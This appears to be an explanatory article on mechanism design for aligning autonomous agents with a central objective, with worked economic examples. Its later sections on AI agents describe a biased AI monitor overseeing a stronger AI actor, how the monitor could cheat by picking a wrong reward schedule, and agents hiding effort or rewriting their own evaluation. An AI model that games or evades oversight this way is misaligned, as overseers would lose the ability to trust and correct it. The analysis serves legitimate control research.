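# Incentive schemes that align autonomous agents with a central objective

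## What these schemes are and the terms needed to judge them

An incentive scheme for autonomous agents is a set of rules, payments and checks that one party uses to try to get others to serve its goal. The others have their own aims, know things the first party does not, and make some of the decisions. The party that sets the rules is the *centre*, each of the others is a *node*, and the quantity the centre wants to be high is the *central objective*. The theory of such schemes is part of game theory and the economics of organisations, and much of it is called mechanism design.

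A firm and its divisions are the textbook case. Head office wants to maximise profit for the whole company. A division manager knows what the machines can produce and what parts cost to make, and wants a bigger budget and an easier target. On an electricity grid, the operator wants supply to meet demand cheaply throughout the day. The nodes are households whose batteries, heat pumps and car chargers run on settings that suit their owners, and the operator doesn't know when each car must be charged. A developer that runs many AI agents on a common project is also a centre if the agents optimise objectives that differ from the developer's and act on files or customer messages that the developer never reads.

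The central objective need not equal the sum of what the agents want. For example, a head office wants profit and gives no weight to a manager's wish for a quiet life. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, lets the designer choose any goal, such as one seller's profit or everyone's welfare.

In these schemes, the centre sets rules, budgets and prices and audits the agents, who send back reports, bids and complaints. The agents also make real decisions of their own, so the arrangement is a hybrid of command and independence. It has no single accepted name. Economists write about delegation and incentives, engineers about distributed control, and political scientists about accountability. The economists' terms are the most exact.

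### Hurwicz's problem

Those terms go back largely to Leonid Hurwicz, one of the three economists who shared the 2007 prize. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* that economists had traditionally taken the economic system as given, and that the word "design" means the system is now the unknown that the analyst has to find.

Hurwicz's prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), calls a process informationally decentralised when each unit starts out with information only about itself. The units then have to exchange messages before the whole can work well. One can study how much messaging this takes while assuming that everyone tells the truth, but Paul Samuelson had undermined that assumption in the 1950s. If people pay for a public good according to how much they say they want it, each of them gains by understating. Truth-telling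 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of that payment rule. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The centre thus has to collect scattered information from people who can see how their answers will affect what they pay.

The centre can design the *mechanism*, a rule that fixes who may report or do what, and what each node receives as a result. A sealed-bid auction for a repair contract is one example. Hurwicz distinguishes the mechanism from the game played under it, because the game also includes how much each player likes each outcome. If a division manager becomes more ambitious, that changes the game but not the mechanism. The centre can alter the nodes' payoffs only by changing the mechanism.

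### Hidden information and hidden action

An agent can mislead the centre about what it knows, or it can do something other than what the centre asked. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) calls the first problem adverse selection, or hidden information, and the second moral hazard, or hidden action. For example, a division exploits hidden information when it overstates its costs to win a budget, and a manager exploits hidden action by neglecting the project once the budget arrives.

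Myerson's example of hidden information has one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. Under this rule, a seller whose true value is $0 gains by lying if he expects the buyer to be honest. If he reports $0, he sells at $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90, for an expected profit of $45.

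The mediator can fix the plan by making the lie less profitable. Suppose that when exactly one trader reports the value that makes a deal hard, the sale goes through only five times in six, at that trader's reported value ($80 for a reluctant seller, $20 for a reluctant buyer). The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he is honest or not, so he has no reason to lie. But over all combinations of values, one time in twelve the traders fail to make a sale that would have benefited both. Myerson shows that no honest plan can lower this figure while both remain free to refuse a losing trade.

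### Incentive compatibility, participation and rent

The repaired plan is *incentive compatible*, meaning that each node does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. A plan is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if honesty is best whatever the other nodes do. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid has this property, because a bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he wins. A weaker property, incentive compatibility in Bayesian equilibrium, holds if honesty is best on average, given what a node believes about the others and provided that they are honest too.

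The repaired trading plan is incentive compatible only in the Bayesian sense. Suppose the $0 seller overhears that the buyer has reported $100. He now gets $50 by reporting honestly and five-sixths of $80, about $67, by claiming $80. The plan therefore depends on the two reporting separately and in confidence. A centre that relies on Bayesian incentives has to know something about its nodes' beliefs and control what they learn about each other. A mechanism with truthful dominant strategies needs neither, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no such mechanism can reach a fully efficient outcome if it must also leave nobody worse off for joining.

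That last condition is the *participation constraint*, which requires that a node do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. A household that would lose money by enrolling its battery will not enroll it.

*Information rent* is what a node earns above its cost because the centre does not know that cost. For example, a division may be able to make a part for $60 when head office cannot rule out a cost of $80. If head office needs the part at either cost, it pays $80 and the division keeps the extra $20.

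Hidden action also produces rents, which can make a worthwhile project unprofitable for the centre. In another of Myerson's examples, a project needs capital of 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and gains a private benefit of 30. With diligence the project returns 120 on average, a surplus of 20. But the centre sees only success or failure, so it can reward diligence only through a bonus for success. If the manager has no money of his own to forfeit, that bonus must be at least 120. At that level diligence earns him 60 on average, the same as abuse, which earns him an average bonus of 30 plus the private benefit of 30. After paying the expected bonus of 60, the centre loses 40 on average. If the manager is free to refuse the job, the centre can come out ahead only if he puts up more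 than 40 of his own as collateral. Alternatively, the centre could drop the participation constraint, conscript the manager and threaten him with a punishment worth 120 to him if the project fails. Myerson calculates that the centre would then keep the full surplus of 20, but calls this solution terrible.

A scheme that encourages hidden effort can make it harder to get honest information. Suppose the centre cannot observe a manager's talent, which he cannot change. If it pays all managers only their normal wage, it can ask them whether they are good enough, since a bad manager gains nothing by getting the project. Once managers own a share of the proceeds, as they should if effort is the worry, the bad ones have a reason to pose as good. Myerson concludes that, in general, ownership helps with hidden action but may make honest communication harder. A designer who knows only that incentives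 are weak therefore cannot yet tell whether to strengthen them.

For AI agents, the idea is still mostly a proposal. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) suggests leaving the agents' trained objectives alone and changing the rules around them. It gives the example of two agents dividing a cake. Each wants as much as it can get, but the user wants equal shares. If whoever cuts must choose second, the cutter's best move is to cut equally. The example is sound, but it involves only two agents with one simple, known desire, and finding such a rule for a real task remains to be done.

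The cake example also works only if neither agent can grab the cake and leave. Hurwicz argues that every mechanism depends on a similar condition. People who claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself consider only the moves the rules allow, which he calls legal strategies. Players may also have illegal strategies, such as the household tampering with the meter or the manager forging the accounts. An incentive compatible mechanism still needs someone to make the forbidden moves less attractive than the permitted ones and to ensure that the promised outcomes follow. This enforcer has incentives too, which is why Hurwicz titled his lecture "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?"

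### The revelation principle

A mechanism can have any number of rounds, messages and intermediaries, so a designer cannot examine every possible one. The revelation principle makes this unnecessary, because it states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, including equilibria in which the nodes lie, there is an incentive compatible *direct* mechanism that produces the same outcomes. In a direct mechanism, each node reports its private information to the centre. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, several economists independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium in the following years, and Myerson gave it its most general form.

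The proof starts with an equilibrium of the original mechanism in which a node with private information *t*, called its type, sends the message *m*(*t*), which may be a lie. In a new procedure, each node instead states a type *t′*, and the centre works out the message *m*(*t′*), applies the old rules to it and carries out the result. A node of type *t* cannot gain by stating another type *t′*, because this would have the same effect as sending *m*(*t′*) in the original mechanism, where *m*(*t*) was its best message. Honesty is therefore a best choice in the new procedure and produces the same outcome as the original mechanism. If actions are hidden, the centre also works out what each node would have done in the original mechanism, including any disobedience, and recommends that action.

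For example, in one equilibrium of the failed halfway-price plan, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so the object sells for $90 if the buyer's value is $100 and otherwise doesn't sell. The equivalent direct mechanism ignores the seller's report and offers the object at $90, and nobody gains by lying. Every equilibrium of every plan has an equivalent direct mechanism in which nobody gains by lying, so no bargaining procedure can beat the limit of one lost sale in twelve, even if it leads people to lie.

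The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of a direct mechanism, which may have others. This matters in practice because the nodes may settle on an equilibrium that serves the centre badly. In 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a designer can prevent this.

### Why leave anything to the nodes

The revelation principle implies that a centre that collects all reports and gives all orders can always perform at least as well as one that delegates. Suppose head office lets two divisions negotiate over who makes what, and at which price. Their agreement is an equilibrium outcome of some mechanism, so head office could instead ask both for their costs, work out the bargain they would have struck, and order it. It could also order something else, so it might do better. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, states this result for any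 way of distributing authority. Delegation can at best match centralised performance, and in less favourable conditions it does worse because the centre loses control.

The result requires free communication, full commitment and no collusion, all strong assumptions. Free communication means that nodes can transmit everything they know and the centre can process it in time and at no cost. But an engineer cannot record their feel for a machine on a form, and a grid operator cannot question a million households every few seconds. Hurwicz also mentions economies, such as some with pollution, in which messages limited to a finite list of numbers, however long, cannot guarantee an efficient outcome even if everyone is truthful.

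Full commitment means that the centre will use the reports only as it promised. This promise is hard to keep. In a firm, for example, head office learns from a division's report of low costs that it could pay the division less. A division that expects head office to break its promise will not reveal that its costs are low. The absence of collusion means that each agent decides alone.

Local autonomy is therefore justified only if at least one of these assumptions fails. Mookherjee concludes from the literature that collusion alone does not make a convincing case for delegation, which leaves limits on communication and commitment as the main reasons for it. Both limits are common in organisations, so the principle is better used as a benchmark than as advice to centralise. Anyone who proposes leaving a decision to a node must identify what the centre cannot be told, cannot process or cannot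 credibly promise.

Once the designer has named the central objective, several practical questions follow. Which decisions should the nodes make, and what should their *permission set* be, the actions a node may choose among without asking? Where the centre still depends on nodes' reports, what will make those reports truthful when the nodes are free to leave? How can the centre reward a local choice for its effect on the central objective when the node sees mainly its own part of the system? The objective is often impossible to measure directly, so which measures should stand in for it, and when should targets change? How often must the centre audit, and how large must the penalty be? Can the nodes' reports about one another catch what central audits miss? What will keep the nodes, or a node and its auditor, from making a *side contract*, a hidden agreement to act jointly against the centre?

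## Dividing decisions between the centre and the nodes

A centre that cannot receive and process all the information has to let some nodes make decisions, and it often lets one node deal with the others on its behalf. For example, a head office appoints a division manager, who hires the subcontractors, or a company gives a job to an AI agent, which passes parts of it to other agents. This saves the centre a lot of work, but the intermediary now chooses whom to pay and how much, and it has its own interests in those choices.

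### What a middle layer costs

Suppose a part is worth 2 to head office, and a supplier can make it at a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. Only the supplier knows the cost. Every sale would create value, but head office can only name a price. A higher price makes a sale more likely but leaves head office with less profit from it. The best offer is 1.5, which the supplier accepts half the time, so head office earns 0.25 on average.

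Suppose head office pays a manager a fixed sum for each part he delivers and lets him buy it himself. He then faces the same choice head office did. If he receives 1.5 per part, he offers the supplier 1.25, and the supplier accepts only a quarter of the time. Head office's average profit falls to 0.125, and no other payment to the manager would earn it more. Economists call this *double marginalisation of rents*. Each layer buys too little because it is trying to limit the information rent of the layer below, and the two reductions compound.

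The loss can be large even when nodes compete. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a client who recruits workers through an online platform. In one example, a task pays 4 if it succeeds, which happens half the time whoever does it, and two workers each have a cost between 0 and 1. A client who dealt with the workers directly would always hire the cheaper one and earn 1.33 on average. A client who has to use the platform does best by giving it 42% of the reward. The platform then hires nobody if both workers cost more than 0.42, so the task goes undone a third of the time and the client earns 0.77 on average. For a common class of cost distributions, Bai and colleagues prove that the loss from using the platform disappears as the number of workers grows.

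*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an AI agent that chooses which language model to run on a client's task, when the client can't see the choice. If the client pays by the amount of computation, the agent has too little incentive to supply effort that the client can't see. Under a linear contract, the agent switches models when the terms cross a threshold, so the client has to set the terms on the side where the agent picks the model the client wants.

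### When delegation loses nothing

In papers of 1992 and 1995, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed that a centre can delegate contracting and still earn as much as if it had dealt with every node itself. In their model, a manager produces something himself and also hires a subordinate, and each of them privately knows his own cost. Mookherjee gives the conditions:

- The manager signs with the centre and reports his own cost before he communicates with the subordinate.
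- The centre observes the revenue and either what the manager pays the subordinate or how much the manager produces himself.
- The manager is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average earnings, and he can bear losses.

The nodes must also not collude, and the centre must keep its promises.

If the centre observes the payments, it can give the manager a fixed salary plus a share of his division's profit, which is revenue minus what he pays the subordinate. The right share is

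1 / (1 + F(θ) / (θ f(θ)))

Here θ is the manager's cost per unit, F(θ) is the probability that a manager's cost is below θ, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ. If costs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 and this manager's cost is 1.5, then F is 0.5 and f is 1. The fraction F/(θf) is one third, so the manager keeps 75% of the divisional profit.

The share works because the manager bears the whole cost of what he makes but only 75% of what he pays the subordinate. Making a unit costs him 1.5, and so does paying a subordinate 2. He therefore compares outside offers with 2, as if that were his own cost.

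For the centre, the correct figure is 2. If it lets a manager with a cost of 1.5 make one more unit, managers with lower costs gain more by claiming a cost of 1.5, so the centre has to pay them more to be honest. In the formula, this extra rent is F/f, which is 0.5 here and is added to the production cost of 1.5.

Suppose the centre needs one part, which a manager can make at a cost of 1.5 or buy from his subordinate, whose cost is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. If the manager gets a flat sum for the part, he offers the subordinate 1.25 and buys a quarter of the time, although the subordinate is cheaper half the time. If he gets a 75% share of divisional profit instead, he offers 1.5 and buys exactly when the subordinate is cheaper, which is how the centre would divide the work.

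The manager's share of the profit depends on the cost he reports. A manager with a cost of 1 keeps the whole profit, and one with a cost of 2 keeps two thirds. Every manager would prefer the larger share, so it has to come with a lower salary. The centre sets the salaries so that each manager does best by reporting honestly. If the centre can observe the manager's own production but not his payments, it can let him keep the revenue, minus a tax of F/f on each unit he makes himself and a fixed sum that depends on his report.

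Mookherjee and Reichelstein found that the scheme also works in hierarchies with any number of layers if the stages of production form the same tree as the chain of command and each plant has constant returns to scale. Contracts go down the hierarchy first, then cost forecasts come up, and then production targets go down. Each manager needs only one cost figure from each division below.

### How the conditions fail

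If the centre sees only the revenue, it cannot make buying from the subordinate cheaper for the manager, and he again buys too little whenever his own work can replace the subordinate's. If the two contributions have to come in fixed proportions, such as one engine for each chassis, he instead expands the whole operation too far. He counts his own contribution at 1.5 per unit when it costs the centre 2, because the rent of 0.5 is income to him. Mookherjee suggests that this may explain why managers build empires. Baron and Besanko (1992) avoid the problem by having the centre fix the quantity and leave only the subordinate's contract to the manager.

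The order of events matters because it determines what the manager knows when he bargains. If he speaks to the subordinate before signing, he already knows his own cost and the subordinate's and can exaggerate both, so he earns a rent on the subordinate's information as well as his own. In a tall hierarchy, these rents accumulate from layer to layer.

If the manager signs before he learns the subordinate's cost, the centre can charge him in advance for the profit he will make from learning it. But he then loses money if the cost turns out to be high. A manager without savings cannot accept such a contract, and a risk-averse one will want extra pay for it. Mookherjee therefore thinks the theorem is a poor fit for an employee who runs a division and applies, if at all, to supply chains such as defence procurement, where the "manager" is a large corporation with ample access to capital.

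The profit share also gives the manager a reason to overpay the subordinate in return for a kickback. At a 75% share, paying the subordinate an extra $100 costs the manager only $75. If the subordinate secretly hands back $90, the manager gains $15, the subordinate gains $10, and the centre loses $25. The theorem therefore requires the centre to observe what the manager really pays, after any kickback.

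### What delegation gains

In the cases so far, a delegating centre can at best match a centralised one, but it can do better when communication is limited. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein compared delegation with centralisation when each node can send only one message from a finite list. If a manager can report only whether his cost is "low" (below 1.5) or "high" (above it), head office has to treat costs of 1.1 and 1.4 alike, while a manager with authority can fit his offer to his exact cost.

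If the conditions of the delegation theorem hold, delegation provably beats centralisation for any finite list of messages, however long. But if the centre can observe neither payments nor the manager's own production, in some cases it loses more through the manager's self-interest than it gains from his knowledge. A centre that wants to delegate should therefore first make sure it can see what the manager pays or produces.

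This comparison allows each node only one message, which is unrealistic. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008) let nodes exchange several rounds of messages before a deadline. If the centre can check those messages, it loses nothing by signing every contract itself, and it generally gains by letting the nodes talk to one another and decide what to produce. Mookherjee compares this to a large Japanese firm in which headquarters employs all the workers but teams on the shop floor solve production problems. A centre can delegate decisions about the work without delegating decisions about pay. When the centre cannot easily check the messages, delegating the contracts can be better.

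Engineers face the same trade-off in control systems. In *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues point out that higher levels see the whole system without the details, while lower levels see the details of a small part. If the top has the final say, it can coordinate everything but may impose conditions that some part cannot survive. If the bottom has the final say, the top can only publish information and advice. For example, each device on an electricity grid can respond to the frequency, which reflects the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that this approach works less well when nodes are inventive and self-interested, such as investors chasing a bubble. In a third approach, the top sends proposals down, the lower levels send back objections, and the top revises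 its proposals and sends them down again. Their position paper does not measure which approach works best, and it says little about the nodes' incentives to object truthfully.

Delegation also helps a centre that cannot keep its promises. Suppose head office tries to stop divisions from exaggerating their costs by promising to order only a small quantity from any division that reports high costs. Once a division has truthfully reported a high cost, both sides would gain by raising the order. Divisions with low costs foresee this, so they still exaggerate. Beaudry and Poitevin (1995) showed that head office can avoid the problem by publishing a schedule of payments for each quantity and letting the division choose how much to make. Head office then learns the division's costs only after the goods have been produced. Only the payment is left to renegotiate, and any change would make one side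 worse off.

Delegation has a drawback if head office has its own information. A division that chooses its output alone cannot respond to what head office has just learned about demand, and if head office shares that information first, renegotiation becomes possible again. A centre may also break its promise to delegate. For example, an owner who would be too soft on talented workers may let a manager dismiss idle ones. But when a talented worker is caught idling, the owner, the manager and the worker all prefer to ignore the rule. Mookherjee says it is unclear why a centre should find it easier to commit to delegation than to a decision.

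The centre must also choose which nodes to put under the same manager. Mookherjee describes models in which a manager who produces nothing knows the costs of two suppliers. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the centre gains from appointing him if the suppliers' products complement each other. Reporting a low cost for one supplier increases orders for both, so a manager who earns from both has less reason to exaggerate costs. If the products are close substitutes, reporting a low cost for one takes orders from the other. A single manager would suppress that competition, so the centre does better by dealing with the suppliers separately.

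### How much freedom to allow

A centre can control a delegate by limiting what the delegate may offer. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) study a centre that never communicates with the supplier. The centre only decides which menus of contracts, such as combinations of price and quantity, its division may offer the supplier. These menus make up the division's permission set.

They prove that the centre can reach any outcome it could reach by questioning both sides itself, provided that the supplier would still be honest and willing to take part after learning what the division knows. The condition is needed because the division's choice of menu may reveal its information to the supplier. Myerson's repaired trading plan does not meet this condition, since a seller who overhears the buyer's report has a reason to lie. In general, a centre cannot delegate a plan that relies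 on hiding each side's information from the other.

How much the centre loses from this restriction varies widely. In one case, a division knows how useful a purchase would be but likes to spend too much. The centre's best rule is a spending cap, with complete freedom below it. If the supplier's costs meet some further conditions, a maximum price for each quantity is enough. In another case, two partners own an asset, and the centre wants it to go to whichever of them values it more. A neutral mediator can always arrange this without outside money if their ownership shares are similar enough. But if the centre has to let one partner make offers to the other, no ownership split allows an efficient outcome.

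Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September, ask how much authority a human should give to one AI system over another. A strong AI, the actor, does the work, and a weaker AI, the monitor, oversees it. The correct action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the actor observes it. The human's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the correct one. The actor prefers to overshoot by some amount, which is its bias. The monitor knows the actor's bias but has a bias of its own, which the human knows. The human can give the monitor one of three degrees of authority:

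- Approval or refusal: the monitor either lets the actor do what it likes or imposes a default action of 0.5.
- A permission set: the monitor chooses which actions the actor may take.
- A reward schedule: the monitor attaches a reward to every action, and the actor weighs these rewards against its own preference.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the actor's is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero. The formulas of Bergemann and colleagues then give these average losses for the human:

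| p | Approval or refusal | Permission set | Reward schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

A different degree of authority is best in each row. A monitor that can only approve or refuse approves both kinds of actor, since it likes the default even less. An unbiased actor then does exactly what the human wants, but with a biased one the human loses 0.09. A monitor that chooses a permission set caps the biased actor at 0.9, which cuts this loss to about 0.063. But because the monitor itself prefers higher actions, it also forbids the unbiased actor from going below 0.2, and the human loses about 0.003. With a reward schedule, the monitor can make either actor overshoot by exactly 0.1, the monitor's own bias, so the human always loses 0.01.

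More authority removes more of the actor's bias but lets in more of the monitor's. With these numbers, the permission set is best only when p is between about 9% and 12%, so a human with only a rough idea of p would usually choose between the two extremes. The monitor's loss never increases when it gets more authority, so its request for more is not evidence that the human would benefit.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how the human could remove the monitor's bias altogether. The human writes a menu of reward schedules, one to cancel each possible bias of the actor, and the monitor has to pick from it. If the monitor picks the schedule that fits the actor, the actor chooses the correct action.

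A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to cheat by picking the wrong schedule. If the actor's bias is 0.3, for example, the monitor would rather pick the schedule for 0.2, which leaves the actor overshooting by 0.1. To prevent this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0, and forbids all other actions outside the normal range. The rewards for the extreme actions are set so that an actor takes one only if the wrong schedule has left it wanting to go above 1 or below 0.

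For example, let the extremes be 1.6 and −0.6. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, the actor jumps to 1.6 whenever the correct action is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it picks honestly. The human can write this menu knowing only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

The assumptions are strong. The monitor must read the actor's bias exactly, the actor must know the correct action and respond precisely to rewards, and the human must know the form of everyone's preferences. The human must also leave the extreme actions open to the actor, because the threat would otherwise not be credible. As a result, honest mistakes can cause large losses. If the monitor in the example misjudges the actor's bias by 0.05, the human loses about 0.022 on average. If the human instead lets the monitor write its own reward schedule, and the monitor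 errs by 0.05 equally often in each direction, the average loss is 0.0125. The menu suits a monitor that is biased but accurate, and current methods of reading an AI system's preferences are unlikely to be accurate enough.

### Letting the nodes make the rules

The schemes above have one centre that writes the rules. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, consider AI agents that belong to different owners, so no single party can give orders to all of them. Their design divides authority among agents, software and humans. The agents propose rules for each task, debate them and vote. The rules become smart contracts, programs on a shared public ledger that carry out agreed terms automatically. Software runs the tasks under these contracts, and humans judge disputes. Each agent's owner puts up a deposit and bears the penalty if the agent breaks the rules.

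The agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Only humans can change how the system calculates the agents' reputations, how large their deposits must be or how many votes a rule needs. This division is sensible because agents that could rewrite their own evaluation could easily earn more without working better.

Ruan and Zhang hope that if each agent answers to its owner, the agents as a group will serve human intentions. Theory gives little reason to expect this from loyalty alone. If agents share a limited pool of resources, a perfectly loyal agent will take too much from it, just as Samuelson's taxpayers understate how much they want a public good. The deposits and penalties would have to change the agent's incentive to do so.

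The authors registered an experiment in advance to test the design. In the main part, 200 agents share a pool of resources and work through 250 tasks, grouped into ten milestones, over 200 rounds. The plan makes 60% of the agents cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. It compares four arrangements, with ten runs of each:

- no rules at all;
- rules that exist only as instructions in the agents' prompts;
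- rules that smart contracts enforce, without economic incentives;
- the complete system, with incentives and simulated human judges.

Halfway through, the experimenters add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc. They also remove 20 agents with good reputations and declare one finished milestone a failure. Another experiment compares the complete system with having no rules, in groups of 50 to 1,000 agents.

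Ruan and Zhang predict that the complete system will finish more than 80% of the milestones, and they will consider the prediction false if it finishes fewer than half. They expect the system to finish fewer than 40% without rules, and a figure above 60% would mean that the rules were unnecessary. They also predict that agents will comply more with contracts than with prompts.

The paper contains no results because the experiments were still running when it appeared. Only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts were complete. Even a favourable result would leave many questions unanswered. Ten runs per arrangement can reliably detect only very large differences, the "human" judges follow fixed decision rules, and the design relies on the trustworthiness of the four administrative agents that coordinate debates and turn decisions into contracts. Under the default settings, the system's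 treasury pays out $98,700 a month and takes in $51,000, so humans would have to adjust the rates to keep it solvent.

Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in which people complied better with rules they had made than with identical rules imposed by someone else. This may not carry over to AI agents. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan ran 180 simulations in which AI agents either debated their own rules or received rules found by an external search. The external rules did significantly better in situations that called for collective action, but neither kind of rule improved the outcome in two-party trading. These results support having the centre test rules before imposing them, at least where the nodes share a task and the centre can measure how well they do it.

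### Signs that authority is in the wrong place

The models suggest several warning signs, though Mookherjee found that researchers had barely connected this theory to data on real firms. Each sign can also have an innocent cause, so finding one is only a reason to investigate.

A manager probably has too much freedom, or the wrong kind of pay, if his division keeps making things that others could supply more cheaply, or if work goes undone that someone would have done at a price the centre was willing to pay. The centre should then check whether it pays him on revenue alone and whether it can observe what he pays others. If the division keeps expanding even though the extra output is worth less than its full cost, the centre can set the quantity itself and leave the other decisions to him. If payments to subordinates rise but their work does not improve, he may be padding those payments.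 If every layer earns well above its costs, managers may be learning their subordinates' costs before they sign their own contracts.

One sign that nodes have too little authority is that the centre's orders stay the same when local conditions change. Another is that some part of the system keeps failing under orders that look reasonable from above. Nodes may also stop reporting good news because the centre has used earlier reports to reopen agreements. In that case, the centre should let the nodes act first and pay them according to a schedule it has already published, because more detailed reporting forms will not help.

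When a monitor oversees several actors, the centre can use the pattern of their errors to judge how much authority the monitor should have. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, if the monitor can only approve or refuse, each actor's errors reflect its own bias, so different actors err by different amounts. If the monitor writes the rewards, every actor errs by the monitor's bias. When errors differ widely between actors, the monitor may need finer control. When all the actors err in the same direction by about the same amount, the monitor is probably steering them, and the centre should reduce the monitor's authority or restrict it to a menu. The centre can see these patterns only if it works out the correct action itself in at least a sample of cases.

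## Obtaining truthful reports from nodes that are free to leave

A centre that keeps some decisions for itself must base them on information from the nodes. A payment rule can often make nodes both honest and willing to stay, but it may cost more than the centre can afford.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

Suppose a centre needs two units of a part, and nodes A, B and C can each supply one, at costs of 3, 5 and 9. Each node knows only its own cost. If the centre bought from the two cheapest nodes and paid each the cost it reported, A could claim 8 and still win the order. If B claimed 10, the centre would buy from C instead and waste 4, the difference between C's cost and B's.

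Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out a payment that removes the reason to lie. The centre picks the plan with the lowest total reported cost and pays each node as follows:

payment = (lowest total cost without this node) − (other nodes' costs in the chosen plan)

If all three are honest, the centre picks A and B, at a total cost of 8. Without A, it would use B and C, at a cost of 14. B accounts for 5 of the chosen plan's cost, so A receives 14 − 5 = 9. Without B, the centre would use A and C, at a cost of 12. A accounts for 3 of the chosen plan's cost, so B receives 12 − 3 = 9. C receives nothing, so the centre pays 18 in total for parts that cost 8 to make.

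To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, subtract the node's true cost from its payment:

profit = (lowest total cost without this node) − (other nodes' reported costs in the chosen plan + this node's true cost in that plan)

The node's own report cannot change the first term. The second term is the total cost of the chosen plan, with the node's own cost counted at its true value. The node therefore does best when the centre chooses the plan that minimises this total, which the centre does if the node reports its true cost. This holds whatever the other nodes report.

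In the example, A still receives 9 if it claims 8, but if it claims 10, it loses the order and its profit of 6. If C claims 4 to win an order, it displaces B but receives only 5 for a part that costs it 9.

A node's profit equals the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost, which is 6 for A and 4 for B. This is never negative, so no node loses by joining if it would earn nothing elsewhere. But the rule protects the centre only against nodes that act alone. If A persuaded C to claim a cost of 20, A and B would each receive 20. The rule also relies on competition. If only A and B existed, the centre would have no plan without A, so to set A's payment it would have to work out how much it would lose by being a part short.

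### The price of truth

The centre in the example pays 10 more than the parts cost. This excess is the nodes' information rent, and it can be larger than the surplus the purchase creates. If each part is worth 8 to the centre, the purchase creates a surplus of 8, but the centre loses 2.

The centre can protect itself by announcing the most it will pay for a part. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy, because the cap doesn't depend on anyone's report. The best cap depends on what the centre believes about costs. If it thinks every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, the extra rent F/f, which also appeared in the delegation formula, equals the cost itself. A part that costs 4 to make then effectively costs the centre 8, so the best cap is 4. The centre buys one part, from A, and earns 4 instead of losing 2. But it goes without B's part, which is worth 3 more than it would cost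 to make.

A centre with its own money can choose between paying the information rent and buying less. A head office that only brokers a sale between two divisions, and wants the arrangement to break even, is worse off. Suppose the selling division values an object at 40 and the buying division values it at 70. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70, so head office has to cover the shortfall of 30, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

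Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether the broker could avoid this by settling for honesty in Bayesian equilibrium. They proved that it cannot under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer trade a single indivisible object, and both care only about their average gain in money.
- Each knows only their own value, and the two values are statistically independent.
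- Each value can lie anywhere in some interval, with a positive probability density throughout.
- The two intervals overlap at more than a single point.

No mechanism can then meet four conditions at once: honesty is an equilibrium, both sides are willing to take part once they know their own values, no outside money is needed, and the object always goes to whoever values it more.

Because of the condition about intervals, the theorem doesn't cover Myerson's trading example, in which each side has only two possible values. The values that make a deal easy there, $0 for the seller and $100 for the buyer, each have a probability of 50%. If each probability were 40% or less, the traders could set the price at the reluctant party's value when only one of them is reluctant, and at $50 when neither is. Nobody would then gain by lying, and every worthwhile trade would go through.

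When the theorem applies, the designer has to give something up. The table shows the loss from each choice when both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Perfect trading would then produce an average gain of 1/6 per pair.

| Property given up | What the designer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25 | 44% of worthwhile sales fail, and with them 16% of the total gain |
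| A balanced budget | Brings in outside money | 1/6 per pair on average, as much as the trade itself gains |
| Freedom to leave | Binds both sides before they learn their values and splits the gain equally | Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 expect to lose |

By the revelation principle, the designer gains nothing by giving up honesty. For most organisations, the least harmful choice in the table is to lose some trades, since the trades that fail have the smallest gains. A firm can also bind its divisions in advance because they cannot easily leave, but this option isn't available to a platform whose members can quit at any time.

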